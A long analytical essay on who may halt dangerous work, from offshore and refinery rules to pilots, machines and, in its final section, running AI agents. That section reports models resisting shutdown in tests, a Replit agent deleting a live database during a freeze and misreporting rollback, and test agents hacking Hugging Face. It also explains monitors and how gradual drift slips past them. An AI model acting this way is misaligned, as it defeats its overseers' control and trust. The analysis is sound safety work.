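At Little Rock, the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around. A wind limit alone doesn't establish whether a first officer may order a go-around or only suggest one. Procedures for dangerous work give stop authority to everyone present, a named person in charge, an outside body or the machine.

| Who can order the stop | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
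|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone present | Workers on a US offshore rig | Whoever sees the danger can act at once | People may leave it to each other, or stop something that is dangerous to stop |
| A named person in charge | The operator of a refinery unit | Knows how to stop the process safely | May be absent, mistaken or eager to finish |
| An outside body | A government safety inspector | Has no production schedule to keep | Often arrives after the damage is done |
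| The machine | A trip on a reactor | Can act within a second, whatever the operators want | A faulty sensor can set it off |

Most dangerous workplaces combine several of these. The US rules for offshore drilling are a useful model because they set out in detail how everyone's power to stop work fits with one person's final authority.

### The US offshore rules

When the Macondo well blew out, BP and Transocean already had programmes that let workers stop unsafe work. BSEE later made such programmes compulsory across the US offshore industry in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013). Companies had until June 2014 to comply with most of it.

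Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, as it stood in August 2026, a company must grant all personnel, including contractors' workers, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when they see an imminent danger. They may also decline a task. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely and in an orderly way. A painter who smells gas can therefore order a halt, while the driller in charge of the job decides which valve to close first.

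The company must also choose one person for each facility to hold "ultimate work authority", the authority to make final decisions about operations there. Everyone on board must always know who this person is, including when the role passes to someone else. In an emergency, the person holding this authority may take whatever action they judge most effective.

Work may resume only when this person determines that the danger has gone or never existed. Somebody must record the decision in writing "as soon as practicable". The crew can therefore restart first and write the record afterwards, so the record is useful to an investigator but is a weak check on the decision. The rule also doesn't specify what evidence this person needs, or require them to consult the worker who ordered the stop.

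The word "imminent" may cause more trouble. The regulation defines imminent danger as anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The definition sets no time limit, so a well with failed cement could qualify hours before it blows out. But a worker who remembers only the word may think the authority applies only when something is about to explode. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that the loss of a critical barrier should justify a stop even if the danger isn't imminent. That would be a clearer trigger, because a crew can usually tell that a barrier has failed before anyone can tell how soon the failure will cause harm.

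Companies must explain stop authority to new workers, review it at safety meetings and include it in the written hazard analysis for each job. They keep records of this training for two years. An inspector can check that a rig held the training, but this doesn't show whether workers believe they can use the authority. During the consultation, one commenter proposed an independent, anonymous survey of each company's safety culture at least every three years. BSEE replied in the Federal Register that it saw value in the idea and would consider it for the future. The 2026 text does not require such a survey.

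### Piper Alpha: waiting for permission

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The explosion and fires killed 167 people.

The Claymore and Tartan platforms shared an oil pipeline to shore with Piper Alpha, and both kept producing after the explosion. Their pumping kept up the pressure in the shared line, so oil flowed back towards the broken pipe on Piper Alpha and fed the fire. Claymore continued for about an hour. Its manager tried to consult the company's office on shore, even though a senior colleague on the platform was urging him to shut down.

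Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the managers of both platforms should have stopped production earlier. He found them poorly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. It is hard to say how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved, because the large gas pipelines that burst during the fire already held enough gas to burn for a long time.

Claymore's manager was in charge of his platform and could have stopped its production. But if he believed he needed the shore office to agree, in practice he could only recommend a stop. He also had reasons to hesitate, since shutting down would cost the company a lot of money, he could not see how badly Piper Alpha was damaged, and the fire was not on his platform. A rule that gives someone stop authority should therefore say that they need not call anyone first. It helps if their superiors have told them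 so in person and have backed somebody who once stopped for no good reason.

The US rule partly addresses this problem by requiring that one person hold ultimate work authority over several facilities when they are attached and working together, or working close to each other. It's unclear whether that would cover platforms like these, which stood many miles apart and were connected only by pipelines.

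A halt condition would have been more reliable than a better chain of command. It could have required each manager to stop pumping if anyone reported a fire on a connected platform or if that platform stopped answering, and to call the shore office afterwards. Loss of contact has to count because Piper Alpha's crew, who most needed the other platforms to shut down, were in the worst position to ask after the explosion wrecked their control room.

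### The right to refuse, to recommend and to pull a cord

California's safety rule for oil refineries, in force since 2017, divides the authority to stop work by qualification. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury, and may recommend that the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut it down partly or completely. That operator may order the shutdown without a manager's consent.

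This arrangement suits a refinery, where an abrupt stop can cause a release. Its weakness is that the operator can ignore a recommendation. A refinery could reduce that risk by requiring the operator to record each recommendation and the reason for rejecting it, because an operator who has to explain in writing why a smell of gas is harmless will probably check first.

Refusing a task is a much narrower power than stopping the work. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands.

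In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal regulation that protects workers who refuse dangerous work. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, act in good faith, and have neither a reasonable alternative nor enough time to call an inspector. The regulation doesn't guarantee pay for the lost hours, let the worker order colleagues out of danger, or make the employer fix the hazard. The Court also noted that workers who rely on the regulation take the risk that a court will later find they acted unreasonably. The two men at Whirlpool could therefore refuse to step onto the screen, but they couldn't have stopped a willing colleague from doing so.

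Toyota's cord goes further than a right to refuse and puts much less burden on the person who uses it. When a worker on the assembly line pulls the cord, a signal calls the team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches a marked point. If the two of them fix the problem before then, the leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops automatically, so a leader can't let the problem pass by responding slowly. The worker needs only a suspicion that something is wrong, because a needless pull usually wastes just a minute of the leader's time.

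An assembly line is an easy place to do this because it stops safely, the worker can see the fault and the team leader is a few steps away. Other workplaces could still copy the call for help that turns into a halt if nobody answers in time. In the database example, any staff member who noticed misplaced surnames could send an alert that would pause the copying after ten minutes unless the engineer on duty cleared it.

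### Do people use the authority?

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 aircrew members, who reported staying silent half the time when they might have spoken up. Captains were silent least often. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) were silent most often, more often than the flight attendants who rank below pursers. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

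The figure depends on what people remembered and on what they counted as an occasion to speak. Many of the concerns they kept to themselves may have been minor, so the survey doesn't show that half of serious warnings go unspoken. Still, first officers were among the most silent, even though airlines put a second pilot in the cockpit partly to catch the captain's mistakes.

Recordings from accident flights suggest that a crew member usually did voice a concern, so getting people to speak isn't always enough. The captain's willingness to listen also matters, as it did on flight 8303.

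Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry who had formal authority to stop unsafe tasks. They concluded that whether workers stop depends on the circumstances of the work as well as on their own willingness. Workers found it useful to have a policy to cite when they stopped, but they worried about others' reactions, their own credibility and their job security. Focus groups can identify such reasons, but they can't show how often each one determines whether a worker stops.

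*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months that Havinga spent observing work at an Australian water company. The findings come mostly from six repair crews with a total of ten workers. These crews stopped jobs often. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, and workers who went out alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew.

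The crews handed a job over because another crew had better tools or more people, because their shift was about to end, or because the repair would have cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't regard these stops as acts of courage, or even as decisions about safety. They told the dispatcher what the job needed and did not have to justify themselves. One worker said that people who stopped because they felt unsafe could expect colleagues to take them seriously, even if nobody could help at once.

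Written procedures caused far fewer stops than the company intended. Before hazardous work, crews had to complete a checklist and cancel the job if they couldn't meet every item. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. They ticked it, crossed it or left it blank, and carried on, since any replacement crew would have had the same problem. Havinga and colleagues saw only one stop that followed from a checklist requirement. The job turned out to be inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed an observer to watch for trains. The worker remembered this without opening the checklist and called the dispatcher to arrange for an observer. Stopping made this job safer because someone could supply the observer.

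The study counted any job that a crew didn't finish, or considered not finishing, at the planned time with the usual crew. Many of those stops would have happened even if nobody had been in danger, so they can't be compared directly with the occasions in the aircrew survey when people stayed silent. The study also covers a single company, where most leaks can wait a few hours. Still, the crews were less willing to stop when stopping would cause more trouble. They disliked leaving an open hole in a street, and they kept going on urgent jobs when no other crew was available. Workers at the most remote depot, who often heard what had happened to a job they had cancelled, were more aware of the burden on their colleagues.

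An airline crew that breaks off a landing cannot hand it to another crew. The captain also has to admit that the approach went wrong, and the first officer has to contradict the captain. These differences could explain much of why pilots stay silent while water crews stop without hesitation. They also suggest that a company will get more stops by making it easier to stop than by telling people to be brave. For instance, it could keep a relief crew on call or pay contractors for the hours they lose.

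Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises. They add that broader crew training that included it had not been shown to improve safety.

### Should everyone be able to stop the work?

The argument for universal stop authority depends on five claims.

1. Any worker may be the first to see a hazard.
2. Some hazards grow too fast for that worker to find a manager and get permission.
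3. A needless stop usually costs much less than a missed one.
4. Workers will use the authority if they have it.
5. Their authority does not weaken anyone else's responsibility for safety.

Letting more people stop the work can raise the chance that a hazard leads to a stop, but it also increases false halts. Suppose ten people work on a rig and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular hazard. If only one of them may stop the work, the chance of a stop is at most 20%. If all ten may stop it, but those who notice the hazard act only half the time, the chance is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If each person also has a 1% chance of mistakenly ordering a stop on a given day, the rig will have a false halt on about 10% of days, compared with 1% when only one person may stop the work.

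The calculation assumes that people notice and act independently. On the Deepwater Horizon, the workers discussed the readings and settled on the same wrong explanation, so ten people gave little more protection than one. Letting anyone stop the work works best for hazards that some people can see and others can't, such as a worker standing under a load that the crane driver is about to lower. It adds less when everyone is looking at the same gauge.

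When gas is escaping, speed is a good reason to let workers stop the work without permission. Many hazards, like the leak at Macondo, leave time to ask, but the manager may refuse, and in such cases that is the better reason not to require permission. Managers usually answer for the schedule, so they have the most to lose from a delay.

Some stops are themselves dangerous, such as rejecting a take-off after V1 or cutting all power to a chemical reactor. The offshore rule reduces this risk by having the person in charge carry out the stop, and California's rule reduces it further by letting the operator decide whether to stop. A procedure could combine the two by letting anyone halt the work except during a few listed steps, such as a heavy lift that the crew cannot safely interrupt. During those steps, others would shout a warning and the person in charge would decide.

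Workers are least likely to use their authority to stop work when they could lose their jobs for it. In November 2012, an explosion during welding and cutting work killed several workers on a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico. All 24 people on board worked for contractors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a finding by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) that contractors did not stop the work because they feared losing their jobs. The board found similar worries about production pressure at the Tosco refinery in California after a fire in 1999.

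Contractors do most of the work offshore, and made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon. The US rule gives them stop authority, but its requirement to consult workers about the safety programme covers only the operating company's own employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that offshore workers who suffer retaliation have only limited legal protection. Banning reprisals in a programme document doesn't help much if a contractor can lose its next contract without anyone giving a reason. In Britain, Norway and Australia, elected safety representatives can raise a concern on a worker's behalf, so managers don't have to know whose concern it is.

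The last of the five claims is the most disputed. The US rule gives workers responsibility as well as authority to stop the work, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns that this lets a company blame them after an accident for not stopping it. Workers can also be criticized for stopping needlessly. Their best protection from blame may be to avoid looking closely for hazards, since they can't be blamed for ignoring one they never noticed.

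The board prefers the British and Norwegian approach. Under British regulations, safety representatives' powers do not impose a duty on them, and a Norwegian representative isn't liable for losses from a halt. But these provisions protect only elected representatives, so they don't settle what other workers should have to do.

Removing the duty altogether would also bring back the problem at Davis station, where everyone was allowed to press the button but nobody was responsible for doing so. It would be better to let everyone stop the work but make stopping it the duty of a few named people who have the training to recognise the hazard and the time to watch for it. After an accident, investigators could fairly ask those people why they didn't stop the work. If other workers didn't stop it, the company should have to explain what discouraged them.

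### Who should decide that work can resume?

A person can reasonably stop work because of a doubt, but restarting safely requires evidence that somebody has resolved it. Colleagues may blame whoever ordered the stop for the delay, which costs more with every hour. If she also has the authority to restart the work, they will press her to use it. Withholding that authority from her reduces the pressure.

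It is dangerous to let one person under pressure both stop and restart the work, as the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine showed. Its operators could clear a pause with a single key. If restarting had required a second person, that person would at least have had to ask why the machine had stopped.

Separating the power to stop from the power to restart can discourage people from stopping, as the expected-loss rule shows. Suppose the database engineer could clear a false halt in five minutes but has to wait five hours for the head of the data team. The delay is 60 times as long, so if the loss grows in proportion, a real hazard must be 60 times as likely before halting is worth it. She may well decide not to stop. The head of the data team may also know less than she does about what happened.

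The powers therefore shouldn't be separated for every stop. When the crew has found a harmless cause and can show it, the person in charge of the job can clear the halt, as a Toyota team leader does. Someone else should decide whether to restart if the cause is still unknown or anyone involved disputes the explanation. Nuclear plants make a similar distinction in their post-trip reviews, sending unexplained shutdowns to a separate group.

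Requiring a different person to approve a restart offers little protection if that person has the same interests as those who want to continue. In the US offshore system, the company appoints the person with ultimate work authority. That person can cancel a worker's stop order within minutes, and the worker has no way under the rule to call in the regulator to settle the dispute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compares this system with those of three other countries.

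| Country | How a safety representative's concern leads to a stop | Who settles a disputed restart |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two or more representatives report an imminent risk to the manager, who must inform the regulator; an inspector may prohibit the activity | The regulator, if it has issued a prohibition |
| Norway | A representative may halt the work if the danger is immediate and nothing else will avert it | The labour inspectorate |
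| Australia | A representative tells the supervisor, or stops the work if no supervisor can be found | The regulator, after an inspection that either side may request |
| United States | Any worker may stop the work | The person with ultimate work authority |

US workers have the widest power to stop work but the least say over what happens next. The board wants the US regulator to intervene whenever workers and management disagree about a restart. It accepts that this would be only a backstop, but argues that the possibility of intervention gives both sides a reason to agree. That is plausible, since a manager who expects an inspector will want to be able to justify the restart. However, the board compares legal powers, and this doesn't establish that outside review has prevented accidents.

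A company might object that an inspector could take a day to reach a rig. Video and live data could shorten the wait, although an inspector who sees only what the company sends is less independent than one on the rig. The company might also object that one stubborn worker could hold up the work every week. The British requirement for two representatives is a reasonable answer to that.

A smaller change would also improve the US rule. It could require the person with ultimate work authority to write down, before work resumes, what the worker reported, what the crew checked and why the danger no longer exists. The worker would add whether that answers the concern. A worker who disagreed could not veto the restart, but the disagreement would go to a manager outside the operation before work resumed. This would take perhaps 15 minutes when everyone agrees. It would also make it harder for the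 person with ultimate work authority to treat the halt as a misunderstanding and send the crew back to work.

### When may a machine overrule a person?

The pilots of flight 8303 landed with the wheels up despite repeated spoken warnings. A machine that could have taken control of the aircraft would not have needed their agreement. Many railway lines already use equipment that applies a train's brakes if the driver passes a red signal, whether or not the driver agrees.

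The US Air Force has gone further with a system for fighter aircraft that are about to hit the ground. If the pilot loses consciousness or becomes disoriented, the system rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. It acts only at almost the last moment, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

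The Boeing 737 MAX had a system meant to push the nose down if the aircraft was in danger of stalling. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor set it off on two flights. The pilots pulled the nose up and the system pushed it down again, until both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The first crew had never heard of the system, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

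Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, wrote in 2024 about automated systems that are wrong, strong and silent. On the 737 MAX, the system was wrong about the aircraft's angle and strong enough to overpower the pilots, and it gave them no indication of what it was doing. Each fault made the others worse. A weak system with a bad sensor would have been a nuisance, and pilots who knew what was pushing the nose down could have switched it off sooner.

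Boeing's repair dealt with the first two problems. The system now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each event, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back. Pilots are also trained on it.

The case for letting a machine overrule people depends on whether the machine is stopping something or starting it, and is strongest when it can only move the operation to a nearby safe state. A train that brakes for no reason is usually in a safe state within a minute or so, but an aircraft that dives for no reason is not.

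A system that prevented an airliner from landing with its wheels up might have saved flight 8303. It would also stop a crew with jammed wheels and almost no fuel, who would have to land that way. The system couldn't tell these crews apart from the position of the wheels, so it needs an override that pilots can't use by reflex, the way the crew of flight 8303 silenced the chime. It could require both pilots to confirm together that they intend to land with the wheels up. At Karachi, that would have forced the pilots to discuss the position of the wheels, which neither had mentioned.

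Overriding a machine's stop is a restart decision, so similar rules should apply to it. If there is time, the override should come from someone other than the person whose action triggered the stop. A machine that has stopped on a false reading shouldn't restart itself just because the reading has returned to normal, since a failing sensor can also give normal readings. People should also have a way to halt the machine that it cannot block, unless halting it would be more dangerous than letting it continue. The designers have to identify those exceptions in advance and tell the operators about them, which Boeing did not do for the pilots of the first 737 MAX that crashed.

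## Stopping AI agents while they are running

Suppose the company in the database example gives the job to an AI agent instead of a script. The engineer types, "Move the customer records to the new database and make sure none are missing," and the agent works out the steps itself. When the counts differ, it might search for the missing records, write a program to copy them again or decide that they don't matter. Nobody wrote those steps in advance, so nobody could attach a halt condition to each one.

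The language model inside an agent only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, sends the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the reply, such as running a command or opening a web page, and sends back the results. It repeats this until the job is done. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 decisions a harness builder has to make, including what happens when somebody presses Stop. The harness should enforce the stop without relying on the model because, as Perez notes, some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests.

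### What a stop has to reach

An agent may have several operations running when an engineer presses Stop, and ending one doesn't end the others.

| What is under way | What the stop has to do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A command is running | End it, along with any programs it has started | The command deletes a table after the screen says "stopped" |
| The agent has asked permission for a step | Withdraw the request | Somebody clicks "allow" an hour later and the step runs |
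| Helper agents are doing parts of the job | Stop each one and record who ordered it | A helper goes on copying records |
| Tasks are waiting for a set time | Cancel them | The agent starts work again at 4 a.m. |
| Emails, payments or changes have reached other systems | List them so that people can repair them | Nobody knows which customers got the wrong email |

The entries on commands, permission requests and helpers follow Joshi, who also requires that the harness start no new action and send the model no new request after accepting a stop. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can still start an action after a stop, so it should check before every action.

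After a stop, the harness also has to give the model an accurate account of what happened. If it reports a withdrawn permission request as "denied", the model will treat the step as one that a person rejected, although nobody had decided anything. Many harnesses can resume a job after a crash, and Joshi warns that the marker they use for this may remain after a deliberate stop, in which case the next restart continues the work that the engineer halted.

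Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Several firms usually control them. If one firm cuts the agent's connection to a tool, the harness may use another route. If another shuts down the harness's server, somebody can restart the harness elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs needed to find out what the agent did. Effects in other systems are the hardest to deal with, because none of these halts recalls an email or returns a payment. Before each action that affects the outside world, the harness should therefore record it, preferably on a different machine.

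### A stop that only appeared to work

Joshi tested these requirements on Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. In one test, the agent ran a 30-second command, and a keyboard stop followed after four seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness closed about 30 seconds later with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three tries. In another test, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to the end.

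Crewroom displayed the result of the stop without checking it, so its operator could not verify that the system was in a safe state. An engineer who believed the message might start restoring the old database while the agent's command was still writing to it. A harness could instead show "stopping" until the command has ended, as controllers in batch plants report "holding".

This evidence comes from tests of one developer's unreleased program, run in one mode with scripted replies instead of a real model. By Joshi's own scoring, which nobody else checked, Crewroom met 11 of the 30 requirements and failed 14, and the other 5 weren't tested. Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own product, so the fault is probably real, but the tests can't show how many other harnesses share it.

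### Limits on scope, time and money

The simplest halt conditions for an agent restrict which files, accounts and websites it can reach. The harness should check these restrictions first, so that no later permission can override them.

Other limits cap the time, the money or the number of steps. Crewroom stops after about 100 steps, each a request to the model and the actions that follow. This kind of limit stops an agent stuck in a loop, but it does little against a single harmful action, such as deleting a database, which takes only one step. Over about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi counted 40 stops by the user and three at the step limit. One user's habits are weak evidence, but a step limit clearly can't replace someone watching the agent.

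Limits can also multiply when several parts of a program each keep their own. When the model's provider was overloaded, one part of Crewroom made three attempts to reach it, and another part ran that process six times, for a total of 18 requests. The screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10". This did no harm because the requests were only for text, but repeated payment attempts might, so the program has to limit the total number of attempts in one place.

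### Asking permission first

Many harnesses require a person's approval before the agent takes certain steps. This hold point suits irreversible steps, such as deleting records or sending money. The person has to understand what they are approving, but the model usually writes the description of the step, so a dangerous command may come with a calm explanation. Joshi proposes that the harness show its own warning above the model's description.

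An agent that works overnight may ask for permission when nobody is there. Joshi could observe how five harnesses handled this, and four of them waited with no time limit. Granting permission automatically after a delay would defeat the purpose of asking. Joshi recommends that the harness establish, for each piece of work, whether a person is present and, if not, immediately refuse any step that needs approval. An overnight job may then fail at its first unexpected command, but the company can make this less likely by listing the permitted commands beforehand.

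Asking for approval too often is also a problem. Joshi notes that needless requests train people to click yes, and saw one case in which they seemed to push the user towards a mode that asks for almost no approvals. People are more likely to consider their answer if the harness asks only about irreversible steps.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing and running software. By his own account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Lemkin found out only afterwards, so nobody had a chance to stop the deletion. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

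The freeze was a clear halt condition, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had the access to delete the database. Joshi reports a small experiment on a much less harmful habit, a model's tendency to write its closing message twice. In ten real runs, telling the model not to repeat itself did not reduce the duplicates, while a rule in the harness removed them. Ten runs with one model are weak evidence, but the result fits what happened to Lemkin. During a freeze, the harness should remove the agent's permission to write to the live database.

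Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction. Guarding against false statements like the one about the rollback requires checking the state of the database directly and never relying on the agent's description of it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

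Permissions and fixed limits cover actions that somebody foresaw. To catch others, AI companies use monitors, which are programs that examine what an agent is doing and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own training runs and tests. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity.

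If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI writes, they "are expected to pause the activity".

For models at least as capable as its model Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. It requires monitoring whenever Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking abilities, uses tools.

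Under OpenAI's wording, people have to act to pause the process, but some press accounts describe a different rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that an unresolved alert triggers an automatic pause, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the process halts immediately. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) keeps to OpenAI's wording. The difference matters most if nobody responds to the alert, because an automatic pause would still take effect, whereas OpenAI's announcement doesn't say what would happen.

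The rule's main strength is that doubt leads to a stop. Anyone who wants to continue has to prove that the alert is false, whereas before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

The main weakness of OpenAI's procedure is how long it can take to stop an agent. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the teams then use their full 30 minutes, the agent can continue for an hour after the system first detects the activity. Knight Capital's losses happened in less than an hour. OpenAI could instead pause the activity as soon as a top-priority alert goes out, and the teams could use their 30 minutes to decide whether it may resume.

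That would make false alerts more disruptive, and they already take up a lot of staff time. Suppose OpenAI's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly raises a top-priority alert on one in a thousand. Each team would face 100 false alerts a day, which would take 50 hours to clear at 30 minutes each. Staff with that many alerts would soon start dismissing them. These figures are invented, but they show why the rule depends on a very low rate of false alerts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

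### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic, another AI developer, lets an automated system make the first decision. According to Nolan, the system checks each action during a test and blocks any that seem aimed at escaping or abusing the test environment. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

This arrangement is better for a test. A false halt loses one run, which staff can repeat, while a missed halt could let an agent run unchecked on somebody else's computers. The system doesn't need a person to be awake, and it can act before the agent takes its next step.

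Ending an agent's task could do damage outside a test. If the agent is halfway through moving a live database, stopping it might split the records between the old and new databases and leave customers unable to log in. A monitor for that job should pause the agent at the next point where both databases are consistent, or start a sequence that restores the old one. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Nolan's article gives figures for how many violations the monitors miss, so people outside the companies can't yet compare how well the two systems work.

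### Steps that look harmless one at a time

An agent can also drift away from its task. Suppose the engineer asks it to find the twelve missing records. It searches both databases, then the system's logs, where it finds an administrator's password. It uses the password to open a backup server, then copies the whole customer file to a new folder so that it can search faster. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but by the end the agent has used a password that nobody gave it and made an unprotected copy of 400,000 people's data.

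A monitor that judges each action separately may miss gradual drift. If it scores every action for risk from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 50, an agent that takes 40 actions with a score of 10 each will never set it off. A limit of 300 on the total score would stop this agent after 30 actions, but it would also stop a harmless job of 300 actions that score 1 each. Adding up only the latest 40 scores would separate the two cases, since the agent would total 400 and the job 40, though an agent that drifted more slowly could still stay below the limit.

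OpenAI's investigators examine the whole sequence of an agent's activity, which is right in principle, but a fixed rule is more dependable where the boundary is known. The rule "Stop if the agent uses a password that is not on its list" would have halted the search before the agent opened the backup server, and it requires no judgement about where the agent is heading. Monitoring for drift is most useful for boundaries that nobody thought to write down.

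### Hugging Face: the victim stopped it first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the detail that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, which comes from Perez.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed or acted | What they knew |
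|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The wider significance was not yet clear |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage, and later rebuilt the affected service | The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on the 16th | It did not know who was responsible |
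| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | OpenAI had not yet connected the activity to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI made the connection | The agents were its own |

Hugging Face protected its own systems, but it couldn't switch off the agents because it didn't know who owned them. The agents kept breaking into parts of OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. OpenAI could have switched them off much earlier, but the people with the power to do so didn't have the information they needed. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement and announced it publicly on 21 July.

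Some of that information had existed inside OpenAI since May. Stop authority is of little use if the person who holds it doesn't receive the report from the person who saw the problem. In early July, staff also repaired the faults they had found and resumed the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The operators of the Salem nuclear plant made a similar mistake when they restarted the reactor after a shutdown they had not fully examined.

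OpenAI later paused some training and introduced the 30-minute rule. That rule addresses OpenAI's slowness, but not Hugging Face's problem of finding out whom to call. If agents had to carry an identifier that outsiders could trace to an operator, a victim could ask that operator to stop them within minutes. An agent breaking into a system might hide its identifier, so the operator would have to attach it at a point in the network that the agent can't control.

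### What 1,213 incidents show

The Hugging Face intrusion ended with a stop, which is unusual among recorded cases of harm involving AI. Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and excluded those in which AI was incidental. He found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%. He didn't count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete, so he recorded no stop when a security robot hit a small child in a shopping centre and then resumed its patrol, even though the centre withdrew its robots within days.

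Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either no one had the legal authority to use or require an available means, or the technology still had to be built.

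| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as fabricated videos | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For systems that act by themselves over several steps, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. Of the 30 cases, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are far too few to establish what agents that work through tools and accounts usually lack, or whether they mainly need better off switches.

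The 80% figure is not the rate at which people fail to stop dangerous AI systems, because the database mostly records things that went wrong and will miss many cases in which somebody stopped a system quietly and in time. The database also favours recent and visible harms. A fabricated video can do its damage within minutes, so "no stop" is a likely result however good the controls are.

Perez also relied on two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the incidents independently. In about 80% of cases they agreed on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Since most incidents involved no stop, some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez settled disagreements by rules he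 had fixed before applying them to all the cases, and decided some himself. When he rechecked 24 harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five.

The division between missing authority and missing technology is the least secure result, because Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it. He also defined fabricated media spread through platforms as a problem of missing authority, while acknowledging that no one can reliably screen it out in advance. Giving that difficulty more weight would move many of the 236 informational cases into the missing technology category. The gap between informational and physical harm is so wide that the contrast would probably remain, but the exact shares depend heavily on his definitions.

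### What the law requires

Few laws deal with stopping an AI system that is already running. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to the running system. The other four call for measures such as suspending a service or withdrawing a licence.

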